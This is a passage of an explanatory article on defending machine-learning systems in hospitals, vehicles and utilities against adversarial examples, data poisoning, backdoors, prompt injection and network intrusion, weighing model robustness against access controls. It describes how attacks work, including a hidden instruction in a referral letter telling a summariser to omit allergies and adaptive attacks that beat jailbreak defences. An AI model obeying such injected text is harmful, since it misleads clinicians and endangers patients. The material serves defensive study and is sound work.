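# Protecting AI in healthcare, autonomous vehicles and utilities against manipulation and intrusion

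## The systems at risk, their attackers and the terms used

Hospitals, vehicle makers and utilities increasingly use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than a programmer's rules. Training on those examples produces a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input such as an X-ray into an output such as a diagnosis. Much of this software runs in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, lists ventilators, radiation therapy machines, collision avoidance, power grid control and water treatment among its examples.

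Engineers have long practised functional safety, the discipline of keeping equipment from causing physical harm when a part fails. Adversarial robustness instead describes how well a system keeps working correctly when an attacker chooses its inputs to make it fail.

### What AI does in each sector

In healthcare, models check medical images for tumours, pneumonia or retinal disease. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, take clinical notes and answer medical questions. In Utah, a system from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals since January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The patient picks an earlier prescription and answers clinical questions, and the system either recommends a renewal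 of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances.

Calling Utah's AI prescribing pilot "autonomous" could be misleading, because about three months after its launch a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The experiment has nevertheless grown, and Bruce (2026) reports pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

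In a vehicle, models combine camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a picture of the road, predict where other road users will go, and help to plan a path. How much the vehicle relies on these models depends on its level of automation. At Level 2 on the industry's scale of 0 to 5, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 3, the driver can do something else but must respond when alerted. At Level 4, the vehicle needs no human help within a set area or set conditions, so it must be able to bring itself to safety if something goes wrong.

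Power and water companies use models to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and advise network operators. The layer below these models is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. OT relies mainly on the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates pumps, valves and breakers. Where the AI only advises, a false forecast does no harm unless an operator or a controller acts on it.

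### The kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the most widely used vocabulary for attacks on models.

*Evasion* alters the input to a finished model while it is in use. In a commonly cited example, researchers placed stickers on a stop sign in 2018, and an image model then classified it as a speed limit sign. An input altered on purpose in this way is called an adversarial example. Such inputs can look normal to people. The National Academies also describe altered medical scans that look normal to radiologists but cause a model to miss a tumour.

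*Data poisoning* corrupts the data from which a model learns. Some industrial plants run a detector that learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm at anything else. Readings drift as a plant runs, so the operators retrain the detector on fresh data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who can slip false readings into this data can make the traces of a later attack count as normal. They also concede that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The incidents they document involved chatbots, spam filters and malware classifiers, all of which kept learning from whatever outsiders sent in.

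*Prompt injection* is text placed in a language model's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise referral letters, and one letter contains an instruction in invisible type to leave out the patient's allergies. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn of them. The attack works because the operator's instructions and the letter reach the model as one stream of text.

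*Model extraction* means copying a model by querying it and training another model on its answers. A rival firm might do this by sending thousands of scans to a paid diagnostic service. The copy will not be exact, but it can perform about as well as the original, and an attacker can study it at leisure.

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on, and an attacker can use that difference to identify those records. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was in it is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

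*Intrusion*, the oldest of these, means gaining access to a computer, network or device without permission. For example, someone might log in to a water company's network with a stolen password and change a setting on a PLC. The intruder doesn't need to fool a model, and the NIST vocabulary does not cover such cases, which fall under conventional cybersecurity. In practice the categories overlap, because an intruder inside a hospital network could alter scans before a model analyzes them.

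### What the attacker knows

Any claim that a system is secure depends on a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they know, what they can access and what they want. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal numbers. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can often submit inputs and observe the outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries to evade an image classifier. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model's design but not its internal numbers.

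In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an adversarial example on one model, often a substitute they built themselves, and then uses it against another model that they cannot inspect. This works more often than one might expect, apparently because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

Few people have access to the internals of a carmaker's perception system, but it is still useful to test against white-box attackers, who know those internals, because a system that withstands the best-informed opponent should withstand the others too. Real attackers may not use mathematical methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring images.

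### The adversarial example as a formula

Write x for the input (the pixel values of a scan, for instance), y for the correct answer and f for the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

In other words, the attacker looks for the change no larger than e that makes the model most wrong. The limit e is meant to keep the change from being noticed, and ‖d‖ is the size of the change. Researchers measure size in several ways, including the largest change to any single pixel and the number of pixels altered. Stickers on a road sign change a small area a great deal, so a limit on the change to each pixel describes them badly. Unlike a doctored image file, stickers must also work at different distances, angles and light levels.

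An attacker with white-box access can compute whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker raises the loss, then shift every pixel at once in the direction that raises it. These shifts can be surprisingly small, which the National Academies attribute to the large number of pixels.

Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose also that each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and that each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.004, about one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.016. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the total moves by about 6, nearly 400 times as much, though the changes are just as faint. Real networks are more complicated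 than a weighted sum, but they often behave much like one over very small changes.

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually report accuracy on a test set, a collection of cases the model did not train on. A model that is 99% accurate errs on about 100 of 10,000 ordinary cases. This average is useful for planning if future cases resemble the test set. An attacker, however, chooses which case fails and may need only one failure.

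Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model still gets right under every permitted change d. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, since "no change" is one of the permitted changes, but it can be close to zero even when ordinary accuracy is high.

The Utah pilot shows the same gap between typical and adversarial use. Its 91% agreement rate describes the people who happened to ask for renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months, and that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". In the same update, the office said that an outside red team hired to attack the system had identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use.

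Safety engineers also complain that AI error rates are too high for critical systems, even without an attacker. An error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, while the National Academies cite expected failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The first figure is per image and the second is normally per hour of operation, but no plausible conversion closes the gap. The usual remedy is redundancy. Two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 trials will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but the failures are not independent if one person can deceive both sensors at the same time.

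Worst-case results have the opposite weakness, because they show what a capable attacker could do with a given amount of knowledge and access but not whether such an attacker exists.

### How the threat differs by sector

The table compares typical cases. Its first row is the least certain because it is much easier to list who might gain from an attack than to establish who has attempted one.

| | Healthcare | Vehicles | Power and water |
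|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers and motives | Extortion gangs seeking ransom; patients seeking drugs; people inflating insurance claims | Vandals and pranksters; thieves; hostile states | Hostile states seeking leverage or disruption; political activists; extortion gangs; aggrieved insiders |
| What they can reach | Hospital networks, stored images, connected devices, and the text patients themselves supply | Anything the sensors can see from a public road; wireless links; the maker's update servers | Remote-access links, office networks joined to OT, sensor data, field devices |
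| Harm | Missed or false diagnosis, wrong medicine, delayed treatment | Collision; many vehicles misled or stranded together | Blackout, damaged equipment, unsafe water or none |
| Time to notice and recover | Seconds for a ventilator; weeks or months for a misread scan | Seconds at most | Seconds for some grid faults; hours where tanks or reserves help; far longer to replace damaged equipment |
| Safe state | None for the hospital as a whole; staff take over by hand, more slowly | A controlled stop away from traffic | Local only: an open breaker, a closed valve, manual operation |

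A safe state is a condition to which a system can retreat without causing harm. A car has a fairly good one if it can reach it, but at 100 km/h it travels 28 metres every second. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the vehicle, but its perception software wavered between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the braking came late. An attacker could therefore cause harm by making the software waver briefly, without making it consistently wrong. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, add that when a system acts on what it perceives and then perceives the result, an early error can carry through into planning and control and build up over time. Their argument is conceptual and is not based on vehicle tests.

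Hospitals have more time to respond in some areas, but they cannot stop operating. Ventilators must keep running, and patients keep arriving even when staff have to read scans and write prescriptions more slowly without AI. Some errors also go unnoticed, since a wrongly granted prescription renewal can run for 90 days before anyone reviews it. An attacker can be a patient with a legitimate account, no technical knowledge of the model and as many attempts as the service allows. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports concern that patients struggling with addiction could manipulate the system to obtain medicines, although the pilot excludes commonly abused painkillers and ADHD drugs.

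Failures in a utility can spread. When a power line drops out, its load shifts immediately to the remaining lines, which may then overload and drop out too. The National Academies warn that an attack on a grid could also affect hospitals and communication networks. Water companies need electricity for their pumps as well. Protective actions can themselves cause harm. Opening a breaker to protect a transformer cuts power to a district, and closing a valve to keep contaminated water out of the pipes leaves the fire service without supply.

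Most practitioners combine several kinds of protection but disagree about which deserves priority. Some would start with the model, arguing that a system that acts on what it perceives is unsafe if its perception is easy to deceive. Others would start with the points of access, because an attacker who cannot reach the network, the data or the device has far fewer ways to do harm. A third group would start with the surrounding system. They assume that some attack will eventually fool the model, so independent checks, physical limits and people must keep the error from hurting anyone.

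## The case for making the model itself resistant

Researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to start with the model because some attacks don't require breaking into the system. A vehicle's camera has to take in whatever stands beside the road, and a prescription service has to read what its patients type, so an attacker only has to place something where the model will process it. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop this because the attack arrives through the same channel as legitimate input.

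In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri make this argument about vehicles. They regard defences as relatively mature against older attacks, such as false GPS signals and messages injected into a car's internal network. Reliance on cameras adds a newer weakness, because a perception error can reach the vehicle's controls with little or no human oversight.

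An attack that fools one copy of a model may also work on the others. A carmaker installs the same model across a fleet, and a supplier sells the same scan-reading software to many hospitals. This weakness is harder to fix than a stolen password, which a hospital can change in minutes, because a car's model that has been retrained to ignore one sticker may still be fooled by others.

### Adversarial training

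The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2018. It extends the attacker's formula from the previous section. Write w for the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

minimise over w: the sum, over all training examples (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e ]

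The part in brackets is the attacker's problem. The developer then looks for the weights that keep even this worst loss low. Nobody can solve such a "min-max" problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it in a loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, work out how to shift the pixels so that the loss rises, make a small shift, and trim any part of the change that exceeds e.
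3. Repeat the shift a few times, because one shift often misses the worst change.
4. Adjust the weights so that the loss on the altered images falls.
5. Start again with the next batch. The adjusted model has different weak spots, so the old altered images are out of date.

Each shift takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a version with three shifts needs about four times the computation of ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a range of 3 to 30 times in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

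Making only one shift saves computation, but the training can then fail in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a model trained this way that classified 84.89% of ordinary images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest one-shift method still fails like this in half of its runs. An added safeguard prevented the failure in all four runs that the researchers tried, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A slower method with several shifts still gave better results, though it took several times as much computation.

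### How robust the best models are

Most researchers compare their models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

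| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted change to each pixel value, in steps of 1/255 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Robust accuracy | 75.28% | 44.78% | 62.12% |
| Same model's accuracy on ordinary images | 93.6% | 75.13% | 78.80% |
| Best ordinary model's accuracy on ordinary images | 99.50% | 96.08% | 91.00% |

Models have made real progress on the CIFAR-10 test. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) puts Madry's original model at 44% and the best model of 2023 at 71%. But the leaderboard has slowed, and its newest model dates from 2024. It also leaves out some strong results. Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% on ImageNet in 2024, after training a model with a billion weights on a billion images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains in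 both robust and ordinary accuracy from image-generating models, which can supply training pictures and useful internal representations.

Larger models and more data may not be enough to make a model resistant. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation improves results less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that current methods will level off near 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, even with unlimited computation. People also score about 90% on these images, because roughly a tenth of them have changed so much that the original label no longer fits. The right target is therefore about 90% rather than 100%, and the best model is still some 15 points below it.

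It is harder to estimate how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models in the table often have different designs from the robust ones, which exaggerates the gap. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. A scan reader that lost as much accuracy would make 850 more errors in every 10,000 scans, even without an attack. The loss could well be smaller for a scan reader that only has to choose between two or three answers, since the gap between models of the same design was also smaller on CIFAR-10 (7.6 points) than on CIFAR-100 (17.5).

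### What adversarial training leaves open

A robust accuracy figure holds only for changes to the input of a stated size. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained design on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.95% to 11.48% as the permitted change grew from 8 steps to 32.

Training against one kind of change may not help with another. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained models on photographs overlaid with a semi-transparent geometric pattern. This helped the models cope with patterns of new shapes but not new colours. Six people who labelled photographs under similar patterns averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. There is also some evidence that training can carry over to other kinds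 of change. Wang and colleagues trained their model only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, yet it beat the previous best by about 13 and 14 points on two kinds of attack limited by other measures of size.

A robust model does not necessarily recognise objects as people do, so an image that fools it may not look odd to a person. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched a person's choice about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

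These images were a harsh test because the researchers had designed them to make the models disagree. Seventeen robust models that had played no part in making the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring models somewhat closer to human vision, but models still get many images wrong that people find easy.

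General-purpose models are also vulnerable to altered inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tests two freely available models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both lost accuracy when the researchers altered the pictures. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less.

### Randomised smoothing

All of these figures come from specific attacks, and a better attack could lower them. A certified defence instead comes with a mathematical proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test cases for which a checking program can prove robustness. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure, which may be too low because the proof methods are conservative, and the accuracy under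 attack, which may be too high because the attacks are imperfect.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, works with almost any image classifier. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Write s for the strength of the noise (its standard deviation), p₁ for the probability of the most common answer and p₂ for that of the runner-up. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

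R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose the noise is 0.5, the top answer has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up has at most 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The proof depends on how much two clouds of noisy copies overlap, one around the original image and one around the altered image. An attacker who moves the image by 0.64 moves the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues showed that, even if the model's boundary lies in the worst possible place, this move can cut the top answer's share from 90% to no less than 50%, so any smaller move leaves the top answer with a majority.

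A radius of 0.64 is small. It measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.00165 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file has 255 brightness steps, so this is about 0.4 of one step.

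A visible sticker far exceeds this limit. One covering 20 by 20 pixels alters 1,200 values, and if each moves by half the full range, the size of the change is 17.3, or 27 times the certified radius. Stronger noise would allow a larger radius, but noise of 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, and the model has to recognise the object through it. Greater certainty doesn't help much either. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 1.9. A hospital could perhaps run a model 100,000 times on a scan that can wait until tomorrow, but a car cannot do this for every video frame.

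### Proofs against stickers

Stickers require a different threat model, in which the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within one patch of limited size. Levine and Feizi published a simple defence against such patches in 2020. It shows the model one narrow vertical band of the image at a time and chooses the most common answer across all band positions. A patch can corrupt only the answers from bands that overlap it.

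An image 224 pixels wide has 224 possible positions for a band 20 pixels wide, if bands wrap around at the edge. A patch 30 pixels wide overlaps 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 of these bands. If 170 bands vote for "stop sign" and 40 for "speed limit", the patch can at worst move 49 votes from the first answer to the second, and "stop sign" still wins by 121 to 89. No patch of that width can change the result, whatever the attacker prints on it.

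The drawback of this guarantee is that the model works from less than a tenth of the image at a time. Later methods hide only a small part. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) slides covering blocks over the image, so that at least one position hides the whole patch, and compares the model's answers. It reports 83.9% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and, for 62.1% of images, a proof that the model answers correctly despite a square patch covering 2% of the pixels (about 32 by 32).

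These guarantees are much better for a road sign than any that randomised smoothing can offer, but they apply only to patches up to the assumed size. They also cover only a program that picks one label for one picture, whereas a vehicle has to find objects, judge their distance and follow them from frame to frame. How well such attacks work against whole vehicles on the road is a separate question.

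### Poisoned training data

Adversarial training and smoothing both assume that no one has tampered with the training data. Someone who can alter the data may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err only when a chosen mark appears in the input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test images don't contain the mark.

Provenance records are the most basic protection. They show where each item of training data came from, who labelled it and who has handled it since. Developers can back these records with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. Large collections of web images often circulate as lists of web addresses. If a domain lapses, its new owner can put a different picture at the old address, and a developer who checks the hash will notice the swap. However, a hash only shows that a file has not changed since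 someone recorded the hash. If a hospital employee mislabels a scan before then, the false label will pass every later hash check.

A filter flags records as possibly false if they differ sharply from others with the same label or are unusually hard for the model to learn. Scans of rare diseases often fit this description too, so an aggressive filter could remove them and make the model worse for the patients who most need a second opinion.

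Developers can also prove that a model's answer will withstand a certain number of poisoned training records. Suppose a developer splits the records into 101 groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. Each poisoned record can affect only one model. If the vote is 70 to 31, 19 poisoned records can at worst reduce it to 51 to 50, so the answer stays the same. But a hospital with 10,000 scans would have to train each model on about 99 of them, far too few for most diagnostic tasks. Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, also limits the influence of any single record.

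### Instructions hidden in text

Developers defend language models against prompt injection by marking outside text as untrusted, running separate detectors for hidden instructions, and training the models to give the operator's instructions priority. Each measure can make attacks less likely to succeed, but so far none comes with the kind of proof that gives a certified radius.

Part of the problem is that text has no useful measure of a small change. A slightly brighter scan shows the same lung, but one added "not" can reverse the meaning of a clinical note. An attacker who injects an instruction may also have written the whole document instead of slightly altering a legitimate one. Any text is then a possible input, and proofs about small changes are not useful for a set that broad.

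The right output is also hard to define for a language model. An image classifier should keep labelling a stop sign "stop sign", but a language model that summarises referral letters can produce many acceptable summaries. It must also pass on some of the instructions in those letters. The doctor needs to know "Repeat the blood test in two weeks", while "leave out the allergies" is an attack, yet both have the same grammatical form. Telling them apart requires judging who is entitled to ask for what, and nobody has written that judgement down in a form that a program could verify.

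Researchers can prove narrower claims, for example that replacing a few words with listed synonyms won't change a text classifier's label. That proof wouldn't cover the referral letter. The firmer guarantees against prompt injection come from limiting what the surrounding software lets the model do.

### Tests by attackers who know the defence

A defence can appear strong because the test was weak. Some defences disturb the calculation behind white-box attacks but leave the adversarial examples in place, so the standard attack fails but a different one succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

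A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on which standard attack is used to test it. One model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under a common attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a larger gap for a face-recognition model protected by MID, a technique meant to keep training data private. Accuracy held at 88.8% against an attack that only submits queries and observes the results. It fell to 0.9% against each of two attacks that use the model's internals, and to zero when success by any of AutoAttack's four attacks counted as a failure of the model. MID's designers did not intend it to stop evasion, but a tester who ran only the query attack might have concluded that it does.

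AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, because it runs the same procedure against every model. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. To test an unusual defence, the tester has to study it and design an attack for it, as a serious opponent would.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules). Most of the original publications had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For a hospital or utility buying such a product, a low attack success rate means little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to work around it.

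### What partial robustness is worth

Critics conclude from these results that model defences are a poor investment. Supporters of these defences reply that security measures rarely stop every attack, and that partial robustness still makes attacks harder. An undefended model can fail on almost every image after a change too faint to notice. Against a robust model, the attacker may need a larger and more visible change, more queries or more knowledge of the system, and each of these gives the operator another chance to detect the attack.

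The benefit still has to outweigh the errors that the defence adds on ordinary images. Suppose an undefended model is right on 87% of ordinary images and none of the attacked ones, while a robust model is right on 79% of ordinary images and 62% of attacked ones. If all errors do equal harm, the robust model is better only when attackers tamper with more than about 11% of the images. Few hospitals are likely to face that many attacks, but attackers can choose which errors to cause. If each of those errors does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 0.13%, or 13 images in 10,000.

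Few researchers in the field claim that a resistant model is enough. Radanliev and colleagues concluded from their literature review that no single defence protects perception, decisions and actions alike. The risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a robust model fails on 38% of attacked images, an attacker who tries five unrelated images has about a 91% chance of at least one success. A patient who can keep resubmitting a form has many chances to succeed, unlike someone who needs a particular road sign to fail as a particular car passes. A service that limits each account to a few attempts and investigates repeated failures gets more protection from the same model.

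## The case for keeping intruders out first

People who defend hospital and utility networks usually rank attacks on the model well below other threats. An attacker who wants a ransom or a blackout, for example, seldom needs to fool a model, because there are usually easier ways to get it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris apply this reasoning to cancer scans in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Altering a scan without being noticed takes considerably more effort than changing the patient's medical record, and the result is the same.

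### The attacker's cheapest route

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of this view. A white-box attacker computes gradients to find which way to shift each pixel. Apruzzese and colleagues argue on economic grounds that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so a defence can only increase the resources an attack requires, and defenders should start with the routes that attackers actually use.

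Researchers looked for signs of gradient-based attacks outside the laboratory and found few. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They also reviewed 4,600 suspicious web pages. Of the 100 evasive pages they found, 25 restyled the impersonated company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 16 left the name out. Fraudsters have used some of these tricks for decades.

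Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant needed 608. But the winners were two people who took 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12. A criminal who pays for labour would probably prefer the third-placed entrant's method.

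Attackers also rarely face a model on its own. At Facebook, the models that analyse a post's content are the last of four layers of defence against spam. The first three check for automated traffic, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. The first layer cuts off the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them.

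Attackers can break in through a software flaw or a password without having to fool a model. Verizon (2026), the US telecoms company, reported in its annual study of breaches that 31% began with the exploitation of a software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years, with credentials accounting for 13%, according to SecurityWeek. Practitioners often say that the easiest way in is a stolen password, or a default one that the maker set on every unit, and passwords also matter after the first step. Passwork, which sells password software, cites the same study as finding that attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches. These figures cover many industries, so the pattern in hospitals or water companies may differ.

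### What access controls cannot reach

Attacks in the physical world, such as a sticker on a road sign, bypass access controls. Security practitioners sometimes answer that a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more easily put a bag over it. That is a fair point about vandals, but it applies less to an attacker who wants human drivers and the police to notice nothing wrong.

The phishing evidence also supports this view less than it first appears to. The people who made those 100 pages confused an image model without breaking into anything, so their success is as much a reason to test models against crude tricks as to improve passwords. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* had already argued for such tests in 2018, warning that an attacker who only adds random noise to an image's background will succeed given enough attempts.

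Phishing filters are also very different from hospital AI. A misread scan looks like an ordinary error even if an attacker caused it, so a lack of reported attacks proves little. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese rather than new data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which draws on a survey of 271 practitioners, takes a middle position. It finds that all six types of attack it covers apply to AI in actual use, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would really get.

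Raff and colleagues also weigh a robust model's lost accuracy against the attacks it would stop. If 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors do equal harm, a robust replacement for a model that is 95% accurate would have to be at least 94.05% accurate, even if attacks never worked on it. Measures that make attacks rarer, such as requiring a verified account, leave even less room for lost accuracy.

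Raff and colleagues concede, however, that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. From eight case studies, they conclude that robust models help most after a breach has exposed a model's internals, or when customers hold a copy they can take apart. For a model on a hospital's own server, keeping intruders out therefore also protects against white-box attacks, which rely on knowledge of those internals. A carmaker has less of this protection, because anyone can buy the car and study its computers.

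### Logins and permissions

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. An attacker can collect a code through a fake login page and enter it on the real site within seconds. A security key prevents this by including the site's address in its reply. If an engineer tries to log in through a copy of the utility's page, the real site rejects the key's reply because it contains the copy's address.

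Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access that its job requires. A contractor who services pumps might get access to one controller for two hours, through a monitored intermediate computer called a jump host, so a thief could not use the contractor's password to reach the controller the next day. But staff tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs, and hospitals need emergency accounts that override the usual limits, so someone has to keep reviewing both.

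### Dividing the network

Industrial operators commonly divide their networks using the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. The table follows guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies.

| Level | What it contains | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
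| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control screens and supervisory systems for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including stores of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models, and analysis of data exported from OT |

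Ideally, each level accepts traffic only from its neighbours, through a firewall that permits a short list of connections. Between Levels 3 and 4, operators usually add a "demilitarised zone", a buffer network where each side can leave data for the other but neither can connect straight through. An attacker with an office worker's password must then cross several more barriers before sending a command to a PLC.

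A stricter option is a one-way gateway, which has a light transmitter on the operational technology side, a receiver on the office side and an optical fibre between them. An intruder in the office network can't send anything back through it, even if the software is badly configured, because the gateway has no hardware for sending data in that direction. Ordinary network software expects acknowledgements, so a program on each side has to imitate the missing half of the exchange.

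CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the operational technology (OT) network pushes selected data out to the AI, without giving the AI standing access to the network. This arrangement suits a model that only forecasts or advises. A model that adjusts the equipment itself needs a connection into the network, which an attacker could also use.

### One software update, from developer to device

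Software updates have to come in from outside, and an attacker who can forge one may gain control of every device that accepts it. The main protection is a digital signature. The maker keeps a private key that creates signatures, and each device holds a public key that can only check them.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works. Suppose the update's hash is 2, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The maker raises 2 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. The device raises 29 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the two numbers no longer match. Anyone can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no existing computer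 can factor in a useful time.

An update for a hospital's infusion pump might go through these steps:

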